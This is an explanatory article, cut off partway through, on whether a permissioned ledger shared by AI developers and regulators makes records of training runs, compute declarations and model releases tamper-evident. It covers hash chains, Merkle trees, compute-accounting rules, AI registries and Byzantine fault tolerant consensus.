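# Shared AI audit logs: does a permissioned ledger run by several government parties add trust, or does a central operator bring the problem back?

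## How a shared record can show that it has been altered

An audit log is a record of events kept so that other people can check later what happened. A log is tamper-evident if those people can detect a later change to it, even if nobody could have prevented the change. Companies that develop large AI models and the public bodies that regulate them could share such a log, recording training runs, the computing power they used and the release of each model. One design is a permissioned ledger, a database that approved parties copy among themselves and add to only by agreement. Governments have tried such ledgers for voting, payments and other business. People disagree about whether running a ledger jointly gives more reason to trust it, or whether a single body ends up controlling it anyway.

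Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 and declares that the run used 2.4 × 10²⁵ computational operations. In 2028 a regulator investigates the model and finds that the figure in the developer's file is 2.4 × 10²⁴, a tenth as much. Did the developer write that figure in 2026, correct a mistake later, or change the number when the investigation began?

European law already produces files of this kind. Annex XI of the EU's AI Act, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to document the computational resources they used in training. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign as a way of complying with the Act, includes a form for this and gives 2.4 × 10²⁵ as an example entry. Signatories keep superseded versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, and they provide information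 when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, requests it. The Commission gained the power to enforce such requests on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office then receives the latest version, while the developer keeps the older ones. The Code also calls on signatories to protect the documents from "unintended alterations", but that wording does not cover deliberate ones, and an AI Office with no copy from 2026 would have little to compare the 2028 figure with.

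Seven parties could instead share a log: four developers (A, B, C and D) and three regulators (X, Y and Z). In this example, developer A made the declaration, and regulator X asks about it two years later.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. The hash function SHA-256 takes an input of nearly any size and returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the SHA-256 hash of "1", which begins 6b86b273, and of "2", which begins d4735e3a. Anyone who applies the same function to the same input gets the same result, so two people can check whether their copies of a long document match by comparing 64 characters.

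The attack that matters most here is developer A finding two declarations with different figures and the same hash, because A writes both the original and the replacement and could prepare the pair in advance. Yaga and colleagues estimate that this would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts for SHA-256. The whole Bitcoin network, at its 2015 speed, would have needed roughly 3.6 × 10¹³ years.

A published hash can reveal the figure behind it. A compute figure with two significant digits has only ninety possible values for each power of ten, so a competitor could hash them all and see which one matches. A developer who wants to publish the hash but keep the figure private therefore adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it.

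A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. Developer A generates two mathematically related numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it gives to everyone. A computes a signature from the declaration and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact text. Regulator X therefore cannot invent a declaration and pass it off as A's. Signatures do much less to stop A from rewriting its own declaration. A can sign a second one with a different figure and an old date at any time, because a signature does not prove when it was made.

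### A log of four entries

Take a log with four entries:

- E₁: developer B's release record for a model
- E₂: developer A's declaration of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations
- E₃: developer C's compute declaration
- E₄: developer A's release record for the model it trained

The simplest way to bind them together is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. Writing H for the hash function:

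h₁ = H(E₁), h₂ = H(h₁, E₂), h₃ = H(h₂, E₃), h₄ = H(h₃, E₄)

If A changes the figure in E₂, then h₂ changes. Since h₃ is calculated from h₂, it changes too, and so does h₄. A reader who knows the correct h₄ can recompute the chain and will get a different value. But to check E₂ against h₄, the reader has to go through every later entry, which is a lot of work when there are millions.

A Merkle tree arranges the same hashes in pairs. First comes a hash of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single value at the top, the root:

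a₁ = H(E₁), a₂ = H(E₂), a₃ = H(E₃), a₄ = H(E₄)

P = H(a₁, a₂), Q = H(a₃, a₄), root = H(P, Q)

Altering E₂ changes a₂, P and the root, but not a₁, a₃, a₄ or Q. So the root fixes every entry below it, just as h₄ does in the chain, but checking a single entry takes much less work. Suppose regulator X holds only the root and asks for E₂. The keeper of the log sends E₂ together with a₁ and Q. X hashes E₂ to get a₂, combines it with a₁ to get P, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root. X never needs to see E₁, E₃ or E₄, which may belong to a developer's competitors. Doubling the length of the log adds only one more hash to the proof. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for a log of 80 million events, a classic hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that a given event was in the log, while the paper's tree-based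 prototype needed only 3 KB.

The tree also lets a reader check that a log has grown without anybody rewriting its earlier entries. Suppose X received the root, P, when the log held only E₁ and E₂. The log now has four entries and a new root. The keeper sends Q, and X computes H(P, Q), which should equal the new root. If A had altered E₂ in the meantime, the new root would have been computed from a different P, and A could not find a Q that made X's result match without breaking the hash function. Crosby and Wallach devised a way to produce such proofs for any two lengths of log. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces the underlying techniques to Ralph Merkle's trees of 1988 and Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on time-stamping documents, both of which predate blockchains.

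The log still allows honest corrections. If A discovers in 2027 that it miscounted, A adds a fifth entry with the new figure and a reference to E₂. Both entries stay in the log, so in 2028 X can see what A first declared and when A revised it, and can ask why.

### Why somebody else must hold an earlier root

So far X has held a correct root. If X has no root and developer A alone keeps the log, on its own servers, A can edit the figure in E₂, recompute every hash that depends on it, sign the new root and discard the old version. The resulting log is valid, and a computer can do this for millions of entries in minutes. B's signature still protects the wording of B's entry, but A could drop the entry.

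*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on a screening system for AI tools that design genomes, acknowledges this limit in its own audit log. One administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The hash chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but the administrator can rewrite the log from any point and recompute the hashes that follow. Shortening the log is even easier. If the administrator deletes E₃ and E₄, the remaining two entries form a valid chain, identical to the log as it once stood. To detect this, a verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from a source that the administrator does not control.

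Much commercial logging has the same gap, and for ordinary purposes it may not matter. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on audit trails for AI agents, gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which supplies hashes for checking the activity logs of Amazon's cloud customers. The customer has to trust Amazon as operator, which is reasonable unless Amazon is a party to the dispute. Older schemes also assume that the keeper is honest until a break-in, and they protect the entries made before it. Developer A's position is different because A may have had a reason from the start to change the figure.

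Publishing hashes does not solve the problem by itself either. In *Is Blockchain Hashing an Effective Method for Electronic Governance?*, Konashevych and Poblet (2018) describe an official who alters a record in a central government database, then publishes a hash of the altered version on a blockchain as though it were the right one. The blockchain adds no security if nothing connects the new hash with the old one and no citizen still has the original record.

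Regulator X can show that the log was altered if it regularly receives A's signed root and keeps it. When A presents the rewritten log in 2028, X asks for a proof that it extends the root from 2026, and A cannot produce one. A also cannot accuse X of making up the old root, because it carries A's signature. Crosby and Wallach base their whole design on this arrangement. They treat the keeper of the log as totally untrusted and rely on auditors to collect signed roots and demand proofs. At least one auditor must be incorruptible. They also note that if the keeper knows nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper with the records that root was supposed to protect.

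A stored root lets X detect that the log has changed since X received it, but not recover what the log used to contain. To establish that the figure was once 2.4 × 10²⁵, somebody has to produce the original entry, which X can then check against the old root. X also can't use the root to detect changes A made before sending it. If A sends roots once a month, it has up to a month to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

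A declaration that must remain verifiable for ten years needs cryptography that stays secure for that long. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat to them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to quantum-resistant methods.

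A log's signatures look more vulnerable than its hashes. In July 2026 Anthropic published attacks found by its model Claude Mythos. One reduced the work needed to break a version of HAWK, a candidate signature standard, from a target of 2¹²⁸ steps to at most 2¹⁰⁸. That is roughly a millionth as much work, but still too much to be practical. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, points out that the same model found no attack on the full version of AES, a standard cipher from the same branch of cryptography as hash functions. If A's signature scheme did fail in 2031, a forger could produce a declaration with A's signature and the date 2026, but it would not match a root that X had held since 2026. This is a reason to keep old roots with several parties and to re-sign them with a newer scheme before the old one fails.

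### From one keeper to several

Even when X holds the roots, developer A is still the only party keeping the log itself. A permissioned ledger spreads that job among approved parties, who each keep a copy. Only they may add or confirm entries. Each of the seven parties runs a validator, a computer that checks and signs new batches of entries, called blocks. The validators agree on one order of entries through a procedure called consensus.

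In the example, developer A might sign its declaration and send it to the validators, who check that the signature is A's and that the entry has the right form. One validator then proposes a block containing the declaration and the hash of the previous block. The others check and sign the block, and once the required number (the quorum) have signed, all seven add it to their copies. If A edits its own copy in 2028, it will no longer match the other six. The other parties routinely hold the earlier hashes and the original entry, or at least the entry's hash if A kept the contents private.

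*SoK* (Ruoti, Kaiser and colleagues, 2019), a study that drew on 132 industry documents about blockchain, notes that replication protects a record against accidental loss, but a malicious change spreads to every replica. If regulator X owned an ordinary database with replicas in seven cities, for example, an instruction from X would change all seven. According to the study, a blockchain differs because several parties govern and operate it together, so each can refuse a change it considers improper. The study calls the result diffused trust and rejects the popular word "trustless", because users still trust the operators collectively. A large enough group of validators acting together can still rewrite the record.

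An open blockchain such as Bitcoin also has several keepers, but anyone may join without approval. Because one person could pose as a thousand participants, the system has to make influence hard to gain, which Bitcoin does by requiring participants to use computing power. A permissioned ledger doesn't need this requirement because its members know one another. Yaga and colleagues explain that the members can revoke a misbehaving party's authorisation and know where to sue it. But it also matters who controls the membership list. Yaga and colleagues note that if a single entity decides who may publish blocks, users have to trust that entity.

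A central operator is a body that alone controls something the ledger depends on, such as its software, membership, hosting or read access. Regulator X would be a central operator if it alone issued the credentials that validators need. So would a contractor that ran all seven validators in one data centre, even if they were in different parties' names. Ruoti and colleagues do not call a system blockchain technology when one entity controls every validator, because that entity can delete or modify the data, and a compromise of the entity is likely to compromise the ledger. Konashevych and Poblet claimed more broadly in 2018 that most permissioned blockchains have a centralised architecture. But central control comes in degrees. For example, a body that alone decides who may read a ledger can hide it from the public even if it cannot change the entries.

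### Five things people mean by trust in a log

People who call a log trustworthy may mean any of five properties, and each argument for or against a permissioned ledger concerns at least one of them.

One property a shared record should have is that its entries are not changed after the parties record them. This is the property that hashes and signatures address most directly, provided that someone independent holds an earlier root hash.

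Valid hashes and signatures do not prove that all readers see the same log. A could give regulator X a log that records 2.4 × 10²⁵ and regulator Y a log that records 2.4 × 10²⁴. This abuse is known as a split view. Both logs would pass those checks, and each could grow for years without contradicting itself. X and Y would find out only by comparing the logs' root hashes. Validators that follow a sound consensus procedure make this comparison as the log grows. A court or a journalist without a validator still depends on the copy that somebody chooses to show them.

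People may also mean that the entries are true. Hashing can't show this, because a hash function works equally well on a false figure. Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious participant could insert garbage into their log; their guarantee covers an entry only once it has been added. If A declares a false figure of 2.4 × 10²⁴ from the outset, all seven validators will store it. Even an honest figure may be rough, since the Commission's form accepts an estimate in place of a measurement. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss estimating training compute from the hardware or from the model's parameters, and suggest checking whether the two results agree, which requires information from outside the log.

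A fourth property is that no event is missing. The keeper of a log may leave out an entry that somebody submitted, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) starts from the possibility that the keeper would gain by doing so. Developer B can catch this by demanding proof that its entry is in the log. But if A never declares a training run, there is no entry to ask about, and no hash reveals the gap. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues look to measures such as whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters.

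The remaining property is that the log stays available. Crosby and Wallach don't try to guarantee this, because they consider it impractical to stop a hostile keeper from destroying records it holds. If A wipes its servers in 2028, X can use its stored root to prove that a log existed, but not to recover any of its contents. Storing a copy at each of seven organisations is a much better safeguard, as long as some of them keep theirs for the full ten years and X still has permission to read one.

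## What AI developers and regulators would record, and who has proposed it

A rule that slows AI development works only if outsiders can check dates and quantities. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require the leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

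Suppose developer A finishes such a model on 1 March, and a 60-day rule bars the model from working on its successor until 30 April. If only A holds the record of the completion date, A can backdate it by a month and start the successor a month early. Regulators would want a copy of the record made on 1 March, and so would developers B, C and D, who would fall behind if they waited and A didn't.

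*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, says that no organisation controls the whole chain from model to computing power to deployment. It recommends that several partly independent bodies watch one another, and that AI laboratories publish registers of their decisions. Competitors could learn about a laboratory's governance from its register, but not about its models' capabilities. Each laboratory would publish its own register, whereas a shared log would put all their entries in one place.

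### Three kinds of entry

A training-run log describes how a developer made a model. Its main fields would be:

- hashes of the training data, the code and any existing model that the run started from
- settings, such as the batch size and the random seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices)
- the hardware and software
- hashes of checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training
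- the start and end dates, and a hash of the finished model

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two versions of such a log, both kept by data centre operators. The short one lists each workload, its size, and the model and project it served. An operator could probably fake it, because nobody reruns the work. The long one is a training transcript, with the checkpoints and everything else needed to repeat the run. An inspector with A's checkpoints from days 10 and 11 could repeat the training between them and see whether the first leads to the second. But a full transcript is close to a recipe for the model, so A would want to enter only the hashes on a ledger that its rivals hold copies of.

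A compute declaration states how much computing a run will use or has used. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what companies could declare before a large run begins, including the expected dates and number of operations, a description of the data, and the expected capabilities. The list also covers the location, owner and power source of the computing cluster, security measures, and who will test the model and for how long. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already hold all of this information.

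Some of these fields can serve as checks on others. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text). A model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 35 days to complete the run. If A declares these figures but says the run lasted 90 days, regulator X has reason to ask about the discrepancy. Belfield recommends comparing dates, compute, data and expected capability in this way. The comparison catches careless or inconsistent declarations, but A could still avoid detection by understating every figure in proportion.

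A release record identifies a model version, its release date and the tests run before release. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out the fields. An entry would name the legal entity behind the model, the version, its status (on the market or recalled, for instance) and the deployment date. It would give the parameter count, the training compute, the amount and types of data, an outline of the architecture, and the terms on which others may use or copy the model. It would also describe the hardware, security standards, test results, intended uses and monitoring after release. In a shared log, A could add a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so that X could check whether the model on sale is the one A tested.

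### What counts towards a compute total

X may find the figure 2.4 × 10²⁵ in the log, unaltered since 2026, and still not know what A counted. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the computing a developer uses for a project, including discarded runs and the training of any "teacher" model whose outputs help train the final one. They would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, as well as open resources that the developer gets free from others.

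The law counts training computation differently. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The table applies each rule to invented figures for A's model, in units of 10²⁵ operations.

| Activity | Amount used | Final run only | SB 53 | AI Act recital | Casper and colleagues |
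|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Failed and discarded runs | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Training the teacher model | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Testing for national security risks | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10.6** | **2.4** | **3.0** | **3.9** | **10.4** |

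The synthetic data figure assumes a trillion-parameter teacher model generating 4.5 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token. The recital's list is open-ended, so a regulator might read it as covering the teacher too.

A could honestly declare any of these totals, and the highest is more than four times the lowest. The choice of total also determines whether some rules apply. SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶ operations, and McKernon and colleagues suggest the same threshold as one trigger for registration. A's model exceeds that threshold only if the total includes the teacher. Even then, McKernon and colleagues would accept a report within 10% of an independent assessment, so A could report 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, when the true total was 1.04 × 10²⁶.

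Developers have reasons to prefer the low figure. Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million. That sum excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 learned. Casper and colleagues also criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out discarded branches of development.

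Their own rule also has gaps. If A downloads a teacher that B has released openly, 5.5 disappears from A's total, although the resulting model may be just as capable. To stop A from releasing its own teacher for this purpose, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear, because companies don't conduct each research project in isolation. They want developers to submit itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption. For a log that has to remain useful for ten years, itemising seems more important than the choice of rule. If an entry lists its components and the rule in force, X can recalculate the total in 2028, whereas with a single number X couldn't tell a change in accounting from a false declaration.

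### Registries and a platform that observes training

The best-developed proposals for AI records would give them to one national agency. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) published a proposal for a registry in which developers of large models would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Developers would keep the models and data files themselves. They would face substantial penalties for deceptive disclosure, and governments would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model.

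McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed design. Developers would register any model that passed 10²⁶ training operations, 10¹⁴ tokens of data or 10¹² active parameters. The compute threshold would fall to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers would register each model before public deployment and confirm or update its entry twice a year. A government agency would run the registry with little outsourcing, partly to build its own expertise. Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could check whether a developer had registered a model.

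A's rivals would learn little from this registry, which is an advantage for A, but they would also have no copy to compare with the agency's. That matters especially because the registry is updated twice a year, and if the agency overwrote old values, it would erase the 2026 figure that X needs in 2028. Registration at release also misses any model that a developer trains and uses only internally. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration but judged that it would produce less reliable information and burden developers with registering models they might never release.

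Both designs rely on what the developer reports. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) instead built *AIBoMGen*, a platform that runs the training itself and writes the record. A developer submits data, a model and settings through a restricted interface. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and records the software environment and the resources used. It then signs an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into the model.

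In tests by Vandendriessche and colleagues, who designed the platform, it detected unauthorised changes to all the recorded files. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, which added about 3% to the shorter run and 0.2% to the longer one. But the tests ran on one computer with a consumer graphics card, a far smaller scale than 20,000 chips running for 35 days. The prototype also accepts only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression. Developers can't run their own code, because it could bypass or falsify the record. Frontier developers would find that restriction hard to accept, because their training code is part of their competitive advantage.

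Even without those limits, the platform would be a central operator, because it holds the only signing key and only it can write to the stored files. Its designers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a larger version. A would then no longer control the record, but anyone who obtained the key could forge a record.

### Signed records of AI agents' actions

Several designs from 2026 record what AI agents do during long tasks that involve calling tools and other programs. They cover individual actions rather than whole training runs, but their designers measured how much overhead signing adds, which kinds of tampering it exposes and how much it misses, all of which also matter for a shared log.

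*Agent Flight Recorder* stores eight fields for each action: what the agent proposed, which policy checks applied, whether a human approved, what ran, what changed, and the origins of the context, the code and any delegated authority. On mostly synthetic workloads, recording took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Anchoring the roots for 100,000 events on a low-cost public blockchain network would cost an estimated $2.30. A plain hash chain did not detect when the final entry was edited or deleted, but adding Merkle trees did. Only anchoring detected a split view, in which different parties are shown different versions of the log.

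*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that seals each agent run in a signed and time-stamped package. The system rejected all three classes of tampering tested and captured every expected call to a model or tool. But across ten scenarios it recorded only about 65% of the kinds of evidence each was supposed to produce, because it doesn't yet capture some categories of event. The holder of the signing key can also sign a false package that no later check will detect.

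Another difficulty is deciding when to confirm that a record exists. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a system that returns a signed receipt for each policy decision about an AI request. The system handled about 27,000 requests a second when it sent receipts before saving records to disk, but a crash could then erase the records. Saving first cut this to about 240 requests a second and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. That slowdown matters for an agent making thousands of calls, but not for a developer filing a few compute declarations a year, so a shared log could always save the record first. The receipt would then prove that the developer had filed on time.

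*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) separates four events that ordinary logs often merge: a decision, the instruction that follows, its execution and the observed effect. If A withdraws a dangerous model, its managers' decision does not prove that anyone sent the order, that the servers stopped or that customers lost access. A release record with a single "recalled" field would not show which of these steps had happened. *AIREP* also grades records. The lowest grade means that a record is internally consistent, the next that an accepted party signed it, and the highest that an independent witness has vouched for the latest entry in the chain. Abak states that no grade guarantees that the content is true.

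In most of these systems, a single operator or key holder still controls the recording. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which provides memory for AI agents, stores the length and latest hash of its audit log in a separate file on the same machine. An administrator could therefore rewrite both the log and the file, as with *BioFirewall*.

### What the law requires, and who can read it

Existing law divides the records between developers and public authorities. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The developer keeps the technical file, which includes the compute figure, until the authorities ask for it. Since August 2026, the Commission has had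 the power to make such requests, access models and recall them, according to *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*.

The EU AI Act's logging and registration duties mostly concern high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically while they operate, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 49 requires registration of these systems in a database that the Commission maintains, and the public can read most of it. Neither article requires a log of how a developer trained a general-purpose model.

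California's SB 53 produces something closer to a release record. Large developers publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that includes its release date and intended uses. They report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act's duties begin in January 2027.

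An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) discusses an analysis that the arrangement works as a licensing system in practice. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what records it produces.

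None of these laws requires A to give B a copy of anything confidential, or the Commission and California to compare what A told each of them. A could report one compute total to the Commission and another to California. The accounting rules would explain some of the difference, but the authorities might not notice the rest.

### Proposals that use a blockchain

Some authors would replace these separate files with a blockchain. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, propose ETHOS, a global registry that sorts AI agents into four tiers of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. High-risk agents would face audits and continuous monitoring. The plan relies on non-transferable tokens, blockchain programs that check compliance automatically, and organisations whose members govern through a blockchain. It also includes compulsory insurance and a decentralised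 system for settling disputes. ETHOS would register agents, not training runs. Chaffer and colleagues describe their work as a conceptual analysis.

Kulothungan (2025) proposes something closer to a shared institution in *A Blockchain-Enabled Approach to Cross-Border Compliance and Trust*. Regulators, banks, financial technology companies and AI developers would elect delegates to set rules for AI in finance. A permissioned blockchain would hold each AI system's identity, compliance status and audit results, which regulators in different countries could read. Voting power would typically depend on how many tokens a participant held, with caps and extra weight for regulators. But participants could also earn tokens when AI systems scored well on compliance, so supervised companies could gain influence over the rules by complying with them. Kulothungan proposes audits and checks for collusion,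 but someone independent would have to run them.

Other projects have specified who runs which computer, but for different kinds of records. *Framework Implementation Maturity in Blockchain-Based Third-Party Compliance Assessment* (2026) uses Hyperledger Fabric, a common platform for permissioned ledgers, to record assessments of suppliers. The regulator and the assessor each run a computer that approves entries. Suppliers may also run computers to submit proposals and verify the ledger. If the suppliers were AI developers, they could check the record but could not approve entries. The service that orders entries tolerates crashed machines, which is a weaker guarantee than tolerating dishonest ones.

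*A Blockchain-based Traceability System for AI-Driven Engine Blade Inspection* (2026) requires signatures from at least three organisations and records which version of an AI model produced each inspection result. *Compliant AI Infrastructure for Regulated Finance* (2026) proposes recording AI agents' actions in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on a permissioned ledger that financial supervisors could inspect. These designs show that the software can give different organisations different rights, but not whether competing AI companies would accept such an arrangement for their training runs.

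A few proposals involve several parties in the training itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes, including one by Belfield, in which a large training run could begin only after all the required parties had approved it cryptographically. This would give rivals or governments a veto over the run, which is a much stronger power than holding a copy of its record.

There are therefore very few proposals for a ledger of training runs, compute declarations and releases with validators at both rival developers and regulators. None of the designs above specifies one. In their August 2026 survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues found that decentralised governance had "yet to see real adoption in the mainstream AI community".

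Competition law may be part of the reason. Belfield notes that companies can treat release dates and cost structures as commercially sensitive, and that sharing information privately among a select group of competitors can raise legal concerns. Publishing the information or giving it to a government should not raise those concerns. A ledger that copied A's planned dates and compute to B, C and D would be private sharing. Belfield suggests sharing only what is necessary, or going through a third party or a government process. A ledger that holds only hashes fits the first option, but using a third party or a government process puts an intermediary back between the companies.

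## The case for a ledger that several parties run together

Advocates of a jointly run ledger start from the difficulty rival companies have in agreeing on who should keep their shared records. If the seven parties in the example tried to choose one of themselves to keep the log, developer B would object to A because A could edit its own completion dates or leave out B's entries. A would object to B for the same reason. *Transactional Properties of Permissioned Blockchains* (2019) argues more generally that when companies compete in one market, a participant that managed their joint record could manipulate it in its own favour. A notary or a government agency could keep the record instead, with added fees and delay, but sometimes the parties can't find one they all trust.

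Regulator X seems a natural choice to run the database, and within one country that may be good enough. But if X, Y and Z answer to different governments, Y would rely on a database that X's government could order X to change. X might also want to change it for its own reasons. If A declared a dangerous training run in 2026 and X did nothing about it, X might want to hide in 2028 that it had received the declaration.

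Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais, quoted in *A Primer for Blockchain* (2019), think a blockchain generally makes sense only when several parties distrust one another and will not agree on a third party that is always online. In *Tecnologia Blockchain e Auditoria*, Farias, Coutinho and colleagues give Brazilian public managers a similar test. They ask whether several parties need to write to one database, whether it is hard to use a trusted third party that is always online, whether it is hard to decide who controls the database, and whether the parties have conflicting interests. The condition about being online is doubtful for the AI log, because developers would file only a few declarations a year and a keeper that went offline for a day would do little harm. The case for sharing this log therefore rests almost entirely on who would control it.

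Brazil's development bank, BNDES, faced the same problem within a single country. BNDES and the federal audit court founded Rede Blockchain Brasil, a permissioned ledger for public bodies. In the Linux Foundation's *Establishing a New Foundation for Trust*, the bank's blockchain specialist Gladstone Arantes explains that political movements opposed to the bank's activities can exploit public distrust to attack it. Those critics have little reason to believe a record that the bank keeps alone, even an honest one. The network therefore seeks validators from the executive, legislature and judiciary, and from federal, state and municipal government. Arantes says that this way "institutional checks and balances are built into the validation process itself".

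*Blockchain Technology for Public Services* (Lakadawala, Dzigbede and Chen, 2026) connects shared ledgers with Elinor Ostrom's earlier work in political theory on polycentric governance, in which many partly independent bodies share authority and monitor one another. However, its review of 50 studies found that governments usually kept central oversight. *Blockchain and corruption control* (Siqueira, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) reports that speakers at the Brazilian network's launch in 2024 went further and promised "trustless trust". Ruoti and colleagues' objection to the word "trustless" applies here too, because citizens still have to trust that the number of validators acting together stays below a limit that depends on the voting procedure.

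### One round of voting

The European Union's blockchain network uses Quorum Byzantine Fault Tolerance (QBFT), a procedure also available in the software that the Brazilian network runs on. A Byzantine fault is any misbehaviour by a validator, such as crashing, lying, staying silent, or sending different messages to different parties. QBFT follows the scheme that Moniz (2020) describes and proves correct in *The Istanbul BFT Consensus Algorithm*.

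Suppose developer A has submitted its signed declaration of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and it is D's turn to lead.

1. D puts the declaration into a block and sends the block to the other six validators.
2. Each validator checks the block, including A's signature, and sends everyone a signed "prepare" vote for it.
3. A validator that has collected five matching prepare votes sends everyone a signed "commit" vote.
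4. A validator that has collected five matching commit votes adds the block to its copy of the ledger, along with the signatures.

This usually takes about a second, even when the validators are far apart, according to the Hyperledger Besu manual, *Configure QBFT consensus*. If D is offline or sends conflicting blocks, the validators time out and send "round-change" messages. Once the next leader has five, it makes a new proposal. *A Performance Analysis of BFT Consensus for Blockchains* (2024) notes that the new leader also doubles the timer, which gives a slow network more time.

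The second vote prevents validators from adding conflicting blocks if the network fails partway through. Suppose Y collects five commit votes and adds the block, but the connections drop before anyone else does. A new leader takes over and might propose a different block. Honest validators send a commit vote only after seeing five prepare votes for the block. At most two of the five validators that sent Y commit votes are dishonest, so at least three honest validators have seen the prepare votes. The new leader needs round-change messages from five of the seven validators, which must include at least one of those three. That validator reports the block and attaches the prepare votes, and honest validators then refuse any other proposal.

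Designers have made mistakes with this procedure before. Moniz reports that the first version, from 2017, could let two honest validators accept different blocks, and that a revision fixed this but could halt the ledger permanently.

### Why seven parties can tolerate two faulty ones

The number five comes from a short argument in Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, which introduced the protocol from which this family descends. Let n be the number of validators and f the number that may be faulty. The faulty ones may never reply, so the others have to be able to proceed after hearing from n − f validators. But a validator that hasn't replied may be honest and merely slow, in which case all f faulty ones could be among those that did reply. That leaves n − 2f honest replies, and these have to outnumber the faulty ones:

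n − 2f > f, and therefore n > 3f

A ledger needs at least 3f + 1 validators to tolerate f faulty ones. Four validators can tolerate one faulty member, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three. Adding an eighth or ninth validator doesn't increase the number of faulty members the ledger can tolerate.

With n = 7 and f = 2, the quorum is n − f = 5. Any two groups of five drawn from seven parties share at least

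5 + 5 − 7 = 3 members

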